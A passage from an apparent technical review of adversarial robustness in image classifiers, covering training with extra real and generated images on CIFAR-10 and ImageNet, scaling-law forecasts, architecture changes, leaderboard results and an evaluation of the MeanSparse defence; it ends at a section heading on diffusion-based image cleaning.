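The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that includes CIFAR-10 as a hand-labelled subset. The resulting network had 89.7% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained on the same enlarged set without adversarial training reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

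The true labels of the extra images were known for photographs of house numbers, and using those labels instead of guessed ones added at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently used unlabelled pictures from the same collection to improve robustness on CIFAR-10.

Most of the 80 million pictures show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so researchers had to select those that did. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) ranked them with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and kept the highest-scoring pictures in each class. Increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points. A new selection of 500,000 gave robust accuracy 0.71 points higher than the set Carmon and colleagues had used. Including pictures from further down the ranking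 brings in more that belong to none of the classes.

The largest network in that work reached 65.87% robust accuracy with extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images and 57.14% without them. But the collection's owners withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures, so researchers needed another source.

### Generated images

In 2021, researchers began to use image generators trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Diffusion models were the most useful. They start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reached 64.20% robust accuracy with one million images from a diffusion model. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also found diffusion models more helpful than generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator.

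*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) compared several generators by training the same network with one million images from each. The table includes the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. An FID of zero means the measured statistics are identical.

| Source of the extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
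|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Random blurry images with each class's average colours and patterns | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN, a generative adversarial network | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

A generator trained only on the original training images can still improve adversarial training. An ordinary classifier trained on those images is already about 96% accurate, so CIFAR-10 contains enough information to recognise the classes. Adversarial training also needs many different points at which to make the network's answer stable, and a generator can supply them. Gowal and colleagues proved that generated images are sufficient for a network of unlimited size if the classifier that labels them is accurate on realistic images, the generator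 doesn't produce images that fool that classifier, and every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing. This explains how even blurry images can help, though a network of limited size benefits more from images close to the real ones.

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than the diffusion model but gives less robustness, so FID does not fully capture how useful the images are. Gowal and colleagues therefore checked whether each generated image was most similar to a training image, a test image or another generated image. Ideally, each case would make up a third of the total. The diffusion model came closest to this, with shares of 29%, 29% and 42%. When the researchers blended pairs of training images instead, 90% of the results were most similar to a training image, which suggests that blending adds little that is new.

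The labels did not have to be very accurate. When the classifier that labelled the images was only 74% accurate, a large network still reached 59.83%, above the 57.14% record without extra data. With a good labelling classifier and 100 million generated images, the same architecture reached 66.10%. A much smaller network trained on those images reached 58.50%, which also beat the record without extra data, so the added data more than made up for its smaller size.

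### Better generators and longer training

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training method but used a newer diffusion model, EDM, which lowered the FID from 3.28 to 1.82. EDM could also generate images of a requested class, so they no longer needed a classifier to label the images. With 50 million generated images, their largest network reached 70.69% robust accuracy, 4.58 points more than Gowal and colleagues had achieved with twice as many images. Its clean accuracy was 93.25%, compared with 88.74% for Gowal and colleagues' network.

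In a separate test, Wang and colleagues varied only the number of generated images. They trained a smaller network for the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy both at its best point during training and at the end:

| Generated images | At the best point | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
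| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training, disappears with 500,000 generated images. Going from one million to 50 million adds only about one point. At that stage, the amount of training limits accuracy. With 20 million images, training the same network for six times as many passes raised its final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling the number of passes lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%.

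Better synthetic images also improved robust accuracy. When Wang and colleagues stopped the diffusion model after five steps, the FID was 35.54 and robust accuracy was 57.78%. With ten steps, the FID fell to 2.48 and accuracy rose to 62.81%, and with twenty steps accuracy reached 63.35%. Five repeated training runs varied by only about 0.12 points, so even the final gain of 0.54 points is probably not due to chance.

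### Changes to the network

Nearly all these networks are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, which scan the image with small learned filters. The two numbers in each name are the network's depth and width, so WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. Its best robust accuracy without extra data is 57.14%, while the smaller WideResNet-28-10 averages 54.44% over ten runs.

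Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for better network designs of a similar size. They recommend deeper and narrower networks, with overlapping filters at the input instead of separate patches. They also recommend using smooth activation functions and adding small blocks that rescale the network's internal features for each image. Earlier work had found that these blocks reduced robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues traced the disagreement to the setting that controls how strongly the blocks compress information, and found that weak compression helps.

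In one direct comparison, the changes raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 from 65.02% to 66.33%. Combined with the training method of Wang and colleagues, they raised the record from 70.69% to 71.07%. This second gain amounts to 38 test images, which is less than the standard error of either score.

The table lists the main advances on CIFAR-10 since 2019. Most set a new overall record, and the two 2021 models show how quickly generated images caught up with real ones.

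| Year | Work | Images added | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* | real | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* | real | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% |
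| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 50 million generated | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |

### A formula for robustness

By 2023, researchers knew that network size and the number and quality of training images all affected robustness, but not how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more images. Bartoldson and colleagues answered this by fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to many training runs to predict how the loss changes with scale.

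They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights. The images came from three diffusion-type generators, one of which they ran with five numbers of steps. This gave seven levels of image quality, with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. Training sets ranged from 5 million to 100 million images, except at three of the quality levels, where the maximum was 30 million. Because hardly any images repeated, the runs measured the value of new images. The project took 238 training runs and more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

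Their main formula is

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

L is the TRADES loss on test images attacked with 40 steps of PGD, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. (The β here is an exponent, not the β in TRADES.) The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23.

- A / N^α is the loss caused by the network's limited size. Doubling the number of weights reduces it by about 15%.
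- B′ / D^β is the loss caused by the limited number of images. Doubling that number also reduces it by about 15%.
- E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of the same quality.

Image quality enters through the last two terms:

B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Worse synthetic images (those with a higher FID) raise E′, which limits how far any amount of scaling can reduce the loss. They also lower B′, so adding more of them reduces the loss less.

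Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The next table applies both formulas to three networks, assuming an FID of 1.82 throughout. Image counts include repeated views of the same image, and the count for the smallest network follows from its computing budget.

| | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | WideResNet-82-8 | WideResNet-94-16 |
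|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 267 million | 79 million | 366 million |
| Images seen | 100 million | about 340 million | 500 million |
| Loss from limited size | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.059 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.107 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Remaining loss | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| Predicted robust accuracy | 70.5% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Measured under AutoAttack | 70.69% | 71.59% | 73.71% |

The predictions are for the PGD attack, which usually gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack. All three networks therefore did slightly better than predicted. One likely reason is that they were also trained on some real CIFAR-10 images, unlike the networks used to fit the formula.

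### Smaller networks and more images

The network of Wang and colleagues was limited much more by its amount of training data than by its size, so it was too large for its number of training images. A smaller network can train on more images with the same computation. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with WideResNet-82-8, which has less than a third as many weights. With about the same training computation, it scored 0.9 points higher.

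According to the formula, the better balance accounts for only about 0.3 points of that gain. Better images and less repetition of them may account for some of the rest. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image, a practical benefit beyond the gain in accuracy. The formula also predicts that a network half the best size for a given budget would need only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss. Another run matched the earlier record with 20% less training computation.

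The study's largest run trained WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images. The generated images came from a pool of 300 million produced by the study's three best generators, and the network saw some of them twice. Training used one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. This network set the 73.71% record. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%, more than any earlier network trained with real images.

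### The forecast

According to the formula, scaling beyond the record run would raise robust accuracy only slowly. With images of the same quality, ten times as much computation would add about 2.4 points, and another tenfold increase about 1.8. With the best generator in the study, the limit would be about 84%, even with unlimited computation. A perfect generator, with an FID of zero, would raise that limit to about 90%, close to the human score that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in a small study.

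Even with unlimited perfect images, coming close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times the computation of the record run. That would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. According to the formula, the best way to use that much computation is to train a network with trillions of weights on tens of trillions of images. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is impractical and that progress depends on more efficient training and better network designs.

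### How far the forecast can be trusted

The formula works well near the data it was fitted to. It accurately predicted the loss on two sets of images not used to fit it, and it came within about a point of the record network's result, though that network was trained with about six times as much computation as the largest run in the grid. But the forecast of 10³⁰ operations is about four billion times the computation of that largest run. It also assumes a perfect generator, while the best real one had an FID of 1.65.

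The predicted limit also depends on which formula is fitted. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted two alternatives, one of which describes more carefully how poor images limit the value of additional data. This formula gives a remaining loss of 0.52 with perfect images, instead of 0.48, which lowers the limit from 90% to about 87% with the same conversion to accuracy.

The other alternative extends the trend of the lowest loss reached at each amount of computation, without assuming a limit below which the loss cannot fall. For one of the better generators at 10²⁵ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50, which corresponds to about 88% robust accuracy. The two formulas with a limit predict 0.61 and 0.63, or about 80% and 79%. The experiments stop too far short of 10²⁵ operations to show which prediction is right.

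Converting loss to accuracy adds further uncertainty. The straight line fits the observed networks well, but it gives 126% accuracy at zero loss, so it cannot hold everywhere. Reaching 90% requires extending the line well beyond the observed accuracies.

Above all, the forecast of 10³⁰ operations applies to only one method, because every network in the fit was a WideResNet trained with TRADES, ten-step PGD and generated images. A different design could have different constants and reach the same accuracy with much less computation.

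### Results since 2024

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), is the clearest test of a different design, the vision transformer. These networks divide an image into patches, here two by two pixels, and process each patch using information from all the others. Earlier vision transformers trained for robustness on CIFAR-10 had been less robust than WideResNets. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to overfitting on too little data.

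They used the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues generated. Their largest network, ViT-L/2, reached 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it reached 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy. They report a 3.9-point improvement on CIFAR-10, measured against the 71.07% record from 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues had since reached 73.71%, and ViT-L/2 improves on their result by 1.26 points in robust accuracy and about two points in clean accuracy.

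The generated images were essential. In shorter runs with a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, robust accuracy under PGD was 56.85% with only real images and 73.77% when nine tenths of the images were generated. Wu and colleagues also used a different optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, but this alone does not explain the transformers' advantage, because it raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy by only 0.11 points.

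ViT-B/2 also needs fewer operations to classify an image, 21.85 billion compared with 38.81 billion for WideResNet-70-16. After the same number of training passes, it reached 71.31% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet.

Robust accuracy still rose slowly with more training. Training ViT-L/2 five times as long raised it by 2.8 points, from 72.17% to 74.97%. The formula predicts a gain of about 2.5 points for a WideResNet that sees five times as many images. Training ViT-B/2 three times as long added 1.2 points, compared with a predicted 1.8. The transformers therefore start from a slightly higher level but improve at a similar rate. At about 75%, they are still far below the predicted limits, so these results do not show whether those limits exist.

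Besides generating images, a diffusion model has internal features that describe what an image contains. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses these features as an additional training signal for the classifier. It reports that adding them to the leading method for training on generated images raises clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it tested the approach with zero to 50 million generated images.

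*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reported the highest recent figure for CIFAR-10. It replaced the final layer of the record WideResNet and reported a rise from 74.1% to 76.4%. Both numbers come from the paper's reduced test, so 76.4% is not comparable with the other scores.

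## Robust classifiers on ImageNet

Robust accuracy on ImageNet at an epsilon of 4/255 rose from 29.22% for a 2019 network to 71.0% for one published in 2024. Up to 2023, most of the gain came from better training recipes, newer network designs and larger networks. The later increase came mainly from training on about a thousand times as many images.

### What larger images and more classes change

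A convolutional network that slides the same filters over a 224 by 224 pixel image does 49 times as much work as on a 32 by 32 one. ImageNet networks avoid most of this by shrinking the image in their first layers. But the ImageNet training set has about 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and adversarial training needs a new attack on every image in every epoch. A run of 300 epochs covers 384 million images, which takes about 4.2 billion forward and backward passes through the network with ten attack steps per image, or about 1.5 billion with three.

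Most ImageNet recipes therefore use one to three attack steps. The smaller epsilon makes this less risky than on CIFAR-10, where one-step training can produce networks with no robustness against PGD. In Wang's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a vision transformer trained with one-step attacks throughout had 50.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Using two steps in the last part of training raised this to 52.3%, and three steps to 52.5%.

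ImageNet's thousand classes make errors easier to cause, since an attacker only has to turn one breed of terrier into another. They also limit the accuracy models can reach without an attack. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classifies only 76.52% of unaltered images correctly. Because ImageNet has an easier epsilon than CIFAR-10 but a harder classification task, a score of 60% on one is not directly comparable to 60% on the other.

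### From ResNets to robust transformers

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) brought adversarial training to ImageNet by mixing ordinary and adversarial images in each batch of 32. Networks trained at one fixed epsilon became robust only at that value.

The oldest ImageNet network that Croce and colleagues list is a ResNet-50 from 2019, with 62.56% clean and 29.22% robust accuracy. A one-step method from 2020 gave the same design 26.24% robust accuracy. Another ResNet-50 from that year reached 34.96%, and a version with wider layers reached 38.14%, the record until 2022.

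Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal's *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) set the next record. They used XCiT, a network that combines elements of transformers and convolutional networks. According to a later summary by Singh, Croce and Hein, the recipe altered the training images only lightly, raised epsilon gradually at the start of training, and penalised large weights heavily. The largest XCiT reached 47.60%, more than nine points above the best ResNet.

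Using a transformer did not guarantee higher robustness. Another 2022 paper, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, produced a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, with only 34.40% robust accuracy. A year later, a ViT-B with a different first stage and a better training recipe reached 54.66%.

### Pretrained weights and a convolutional stem

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) developed that recipe in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* by adding one change at a time. They compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a convolutional design modernised to compete with transformers, and trained both with two attack steps.

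Singh and colleagues first changed the stem, the part of a network that receives the pixels. A vision transformer normally cuts the picture into separate squares of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each into a list of numbers. They replaced this with four layers of small, overlapping filters, with each layer halving the picture's width and height. ConvNeXt starts with squares of 4 by 4 pixels, so it needed only two such layers.

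They also started adversarial training from an ordinary trained classifier instead of random weights. The ordinary classifier has no robustness, but it already recognises the classes. That helps early in adversarial training, which can fail completely on ImageNet. This classifier was trained only on ImageNet's own training images. Starting from one also trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million images, gave no further benefit.

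Pretraining then made heavy augmentation possible, meaning strong random changes to the training pictures, such as blending two together or erasing patches. A ConvNeXt that started from random weights failed to train with it. The last change was to train for 300 passes instead of 50. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, as the changes accumulate:

| | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, new stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, new stem |
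|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Starting from an ordinary classifier | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 passes | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

Pretraining helped every network, but it helped the transformers most. Heavy augmentation added about five points to the ConvNeXts and nothing to the transformers in 50 passes. The transformers may need longer training to benefit from it, but this is uncertain because no network was trained for 300 passes with light augmentation.

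The new stem added about four points to the finished transformer but only 0.9 to the finished ConvNeXt. For ConvNeXt, it mainly improved robustness to attacks not used in training. Under an l2 limit of 2, it raised robust accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4%.

ConvNeXt-T is nearly the same size as ResNet-50, with about 29 million weights to ResNet-50's 26 million, but it reached 49.5% robust accuracy in 2023, while ResNet-50 reached 34.96% in 2020. When trained from random weights with light augmentation, ConvNeXt-T was only about two points ahead of the ResNet, so most of the difference came from the training recipe.

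Size added about eight more points. With the new stem, the four ConvNeXts in order of size scored 49.46%, 52.42%, 56.14% and 57.70%. The last step up probably understates the value of size, because the largest network trained on 128 million samples and the one before it on 320 million. (A sample here is one viewing of one image, so repeated images count each time.)

### Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L

The Tsinghua group behind the ARES benchmark got slightly higher scores by training large networks for longer. Their ConvNeXt-L, which has about 200 million weights, reached 58.48% after training on 384 million samples with three attack steps. That is 0.78 points higher than Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L, which used about a third of the computation, not counting the pretraining of its starting weights. The group's Swin-L, a transformer that compares patches within small windows of the image, reached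 59.56% with the same amount of training.

*MIMIR* (2023) instead changed the pretraining, training the network to reconstruct pictures from adversarially altered copies with parts hidden. A penalty limits how much information about the altered copy the network keeps. Its Swin-L holds the RobustBench record of 59.68%, six test images ahead of the ARES group's Swin-L. On the smaller Swin-B, *MIMIR* scored 55.90% and the ARES group 56.16%, so the leaderboard gives no evidence that this pretraining makes a Swin network more robust than long ordinary adversarial training does.

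| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, new stem | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, ARES group | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 2023 | Swin-L, ARES group | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 2023 | Swin-L, *MIMIR* | 78.62% | 59.68% |

### AdvXL: adversarial training on a billion web images

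All the networks in this table trained on roughly the same 1.28 million images. AdvXL, the method in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adds DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Adversarial training on that many full-sized images would take too much compute, so AdvXL does most of it on very small ones.

Its largest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion weights and cuts each picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A picture of 84 by 84 pixels gives 36 squares, compared with 256 at the usual size. The work per picture is roughly proportional to the number of squares and to the number of passes through the network, which gives an estimate of how the computation divides between the three stages:

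| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5.12 billion | 38.4 million | 6.4 million |
| Picture width in pixels | 84 | 224 | 336 |
| Squares per picture | 36 | 256 | 576 |
| Attack steps | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated share of computation | 91% | 6.5% | 2.5% |

In the first stage, the network trains on each web picture about four times. The second stage is equivalent in length to 30 passes through ImageNet's training set, and the third to five.

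Wang tested the design on a smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, with ImageNet data only and 20 steps of PGD. Training on full-sized images throughout gave 54.5% robust accuracy. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the first stage cut that stage's computation by three quarters and gave 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of each full-sized image saved as much computation but gave at most 49.3%, presumably because a shrunken image still shows the whole object. Without the short final stage, the network trained on shrunken images reached only 39.3%.

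Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels, so the first stage needs a different loss. A text encoder from CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions, turns each caption into a list of numbers. It stays fixed while the image network learns to turn each picture into a similar list. For a batch of n pictures, let s_ij be the similarity between picture i and caption j. The part of the loss that matches picture i to its caption is

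loss = −ln( e^(s_ii/τ) / (e^(s_i1/τ) + … + e^(s_in/τ)) )

where τ is a number that sets how sharply the loss separates similar captions. The other part matches captions to pictures in the same way.

Suppose that τ is 0.05 and that a picture of a horse has similarities of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with one about a deer and 0.05 with one about a truck. The fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.32. The attacker changes the pixels to raise the loss. If the similarities become 0.26, 0.29 and 0.06, the deer caption is the best match, the fraction falls to 0.35 and the loss rises to 1.04. Adversarial training then adjusts the image network to lower that loss.

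The resulting ViT-g/14 has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The somewhat smaller ViT-H/14 has the same clean accuracy and 69.8% robust accuracy. Training ViT-g/14 took about 12 times the computation of the ARES group's Swin-L. Wang estimates that using full resolution and strong attacks for all 5.12 billion samples would have multiplied the computation for ViT-g/14 by about 20.

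### Data, network size and method

Wang also trained a series of networks that shows where AdvXL's gains came from. These figures were measured with 20 steps of PGD, before any training at 336 pixels. "Samples" covers only the first stage.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Samples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
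| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (web) | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (web) | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the largest network scored only 2.4 points higher than the smallest, and nearly all of that gain came from the first increase in size. Training ViT-H/14 on the web data instead of ImageNet added 13.3 points. Larger networks helped more when there was more training data. ViT-H/14 scored 2.2 points higher than ViT-L/16 when both were trained on ImageNet-21K, compared with 0.2 points higher on ImageNet alone.

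More varied images help even without more training. Adding ImageNet-21K while keeping the number of training samples the same raised ViT-L/16 by 1.4 points, and tripling the samples added another 2.2. The effects of variety and training length can't be separated for the two web collections in the table, because both increased together. Longer training on ImageNet alone gave diminishing gains, which suggests the networks had little left to learn from those images.

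The two-stage method made the web-scale runs practical, but it did not itself improve robustness. In the ViT-B/16 test, the model trained with it scored two points lower than the one trained on full-sized images.

The best design also depended on the amount of data. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16, 54.2% to 52.5%. With LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L, 62.2% to 58.5%. The leaderboard's ranking of designs may therefore hold only for training sets of ImageNet's size.

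### Comparing AdvXL with the leaderboard

AdvXL is not on RobustBench, but Wang tested it in a similar way, using AutoAttack at 4/255 on RobustBench's 5,000 validation images. Its 71.0% accuracy under attack is 8.9 points above the uncorrected 62.12% of *MeanSparse* and 11.3 points above the best known accuracy of 59.68%. Both gaps are many times the sampling error.

Image size is the main difference. The AdvXL paper does not state its test image size, but training ended at 336 pixels, and testing on larger images raises robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L rose from 57.7% to 59.4% when tested at 320 pixels instead of 224. This surprised them, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixel values to change, with the same limit on the change to each. If the leading Swin-L gained as much, AdvXL's lead would shrink from 11.3 points to about 9.6.

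A second check is ViT-H/14, which had 68.2% robust accuracy under PGD before it was trained at 336 pixels. AutoAttack would probably have lowered this by one or two percentage points, but the model would still have been well ahead of every leaderboard entry.

Croce and colleagues would accept either picture size on RobustBench, because they let submitters choose how to resize and crop ImageNet pictures. Wang has released the weights of both large networks, so anyone can repeat the test or try a stronger attack. So far, 71.0% is only the developers' own measurement, whereas outsiders have also attacked several of the models on the leaderboard.

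### Synthetic images on ImageNet

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from training on generated images, but earlier attempts to use them on ImageNet brought only limited gains. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried again, varying the amount of synthetic data, the size of the network and the training strategy. They found that the loss oscillated during training, which led to adversarial overfitting. They changed the training strategy to reduce the oscillation and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack.

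This network is also missing from RobustBench. Its lead over AdvXL is 0.54 points, which would be 27 images on a test of 5,000. The standard error of a single score near 71% on a test of that size is 0.64 points, so the two results are effectively tied. More importantly, adversarial training with synthetic data can match a result that relied on a billion real web images. Wu, Huang and colleagues credit both synthetic data and larger networks for the improvement, so the 71.54% doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic images.

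The 2026 work on diffusion features, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also reported gains on ImageNet.

### More data without adversarial examples

More data helped AdvXL a great deal, and it may also improve robustness under ordinary training, which takes less compute. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The success rate of attacks fell by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in data, and larger models were also more robust.

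But the attacks in that comparison included random noise, masks over parts of the picture, blur and other corruptions, and changes of artistic style. None of them used the model's gradients to find the worst permitted change, so the trend is weak evidence about accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues' extra images gave no robustness to gradient attacks unless the model was also trained adversarially.

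Training on synthetic images does not by itself make a model more robust either. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that models trained on synthetic images kept a significantly smaller share of their clean accuracy under attack than models trained on real ones. The difference was largest for models trained with class labels. The benefit that Wu, Huang and colleagues found therefore depends on attacking the synthetic images during training.

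Networks can also be trained for robustness without adversarial examples. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) penalises the network when small pixel changes would sharply change its loss, and computes that penalty on unaltered images. Its Swin-L has 79.36% clean accuracy and 53.82% robust accuracy on RobustBench. That robust accuracy is about six points below that of the best adversarially trained Swin-L.

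## Defences added to a trained model or applied to the input

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so researchers have also tried other defences, such as inserting an operation into a trained network or cleaning each image before classification. Some of these defences have had higher reported scores on CIFAR-10 than any adversarially trained network of their time. They are hard to test because many hide the gradient that attacks follow. Attacks designed for them have cut some of their scores by 20 points or more.

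### Replacing feature values near their mean

*MeanSparse* starts from an adversarially trained network and leaves all its weights unchanged. The network's internal features come in channels, each holding the output of one learned filter at every position in the image. The method passes the training set through the network once to find each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then inserts an operator before every activation function, which changes each feature value a as follows:

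output = μ, if |a − μ| ≤ α × σ

output = a, otherwise

The number α sets the width of the blocked band and is the same for all channels. The pass through the training set took 102 seconds for one CIFAR-10 network and 89 minutes for an ImageNet network.

Suppose that a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and that α is 0.25. The operator then replaces every value between 1.8 and 2.2 with 2. An attack might shift three of the channel's values like this:

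| Value before the attack | Value after the attack | Change without the operator | Change with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 2.10 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 2.50 | 2.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2.15 | 2.25 | +0.10 | +0.25 |

The first row shows the intended effect. Values near the mean are the most common, so they should carry little information about the picture, and blocking small changes to them should hurt an attacker more than the classifier. The last row shows that the operator can also enlarge a change as a side effect, because a value jumps when it crosses the edge of the band.

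*MeanSparse* chooses α by trying a range of values and keeping the one that gives the best measured robustness without lowering clean accuracy much. On the CIFAR-10 network of Peng and colleagues, accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss rose from 73.87% to 74.74% at an α of 0.25, then fell to 72.37% at 0.5. On the record-holding network of Bartoldson and colleagues, MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.05 points.

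Inside the band, the output does not depend on the input, so the gradient is zero. *MeanSparse* gives this as a reason for adding the operator only after training. Many feature values lie near the mean, and a network could not learn through an operator that blocks their gradients. The operator also blocks these gradients for an attacker using PGD, and the gradient does not reflect the jumps at the edges of the band.

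### Two checks and an outside attack

*MeanSparse* acknowledges that the operator masks gradients and reports two checks for whether masking explains the gain. Both used a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than the record holder. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent:

| | No operator | α = 0.20 | α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 84.59 | 84.32 | 83.51 |
| Auto-PGD with two losses | 49.12 | 50.37 | 51.36 |
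| Square Attack | 57.37 | 60.30 | 61.52 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 51.56 | 53.89 | 55.50 |
| Adaptive attack, best version | 51.56 | 53.56 | 55.26 |

Square Attack uses no gradients, so missing gradients cannot directly explain why the modified network resists it better. But it was the weakest attack on the original network, eight points behind Auto-PGD, and resistance to a weak attack is little evidence of robustness to the worst permitted change. Square Attack also keeps a trial change only if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. An operator that hides small feature changes could slow that search too.

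The adaptive attack maximises

cross-entropy − λ × (total change in the features that the operator would block)

The second term steers the attack towards features that still get through. However, the attack computes its gradients through the operator, so the cross-entropy loss gives no gradient for any blocked feature. The attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 points more than plain PGD did.

The outside evaluators who corrected the method's l-infinity scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 handled the missing gradients more directly, with backward pass differentiable approximation. On all four RobustBench leaderboards, the best known score of the modified network is now between 0.4 and 0.7 points below that of the original. The operator made the networks harder to attack with standard tools, but no evidence remains that it made them more robust. The modified networks are still about as robust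 as the originals because they keep the adversarially trained weights. Without those weights, the operator provides almost no robustness. When *MeanSparse* added it to an ordinary ResNet-18, the network classified at most 0.03% of images correctly under an attack at 4/255.

### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

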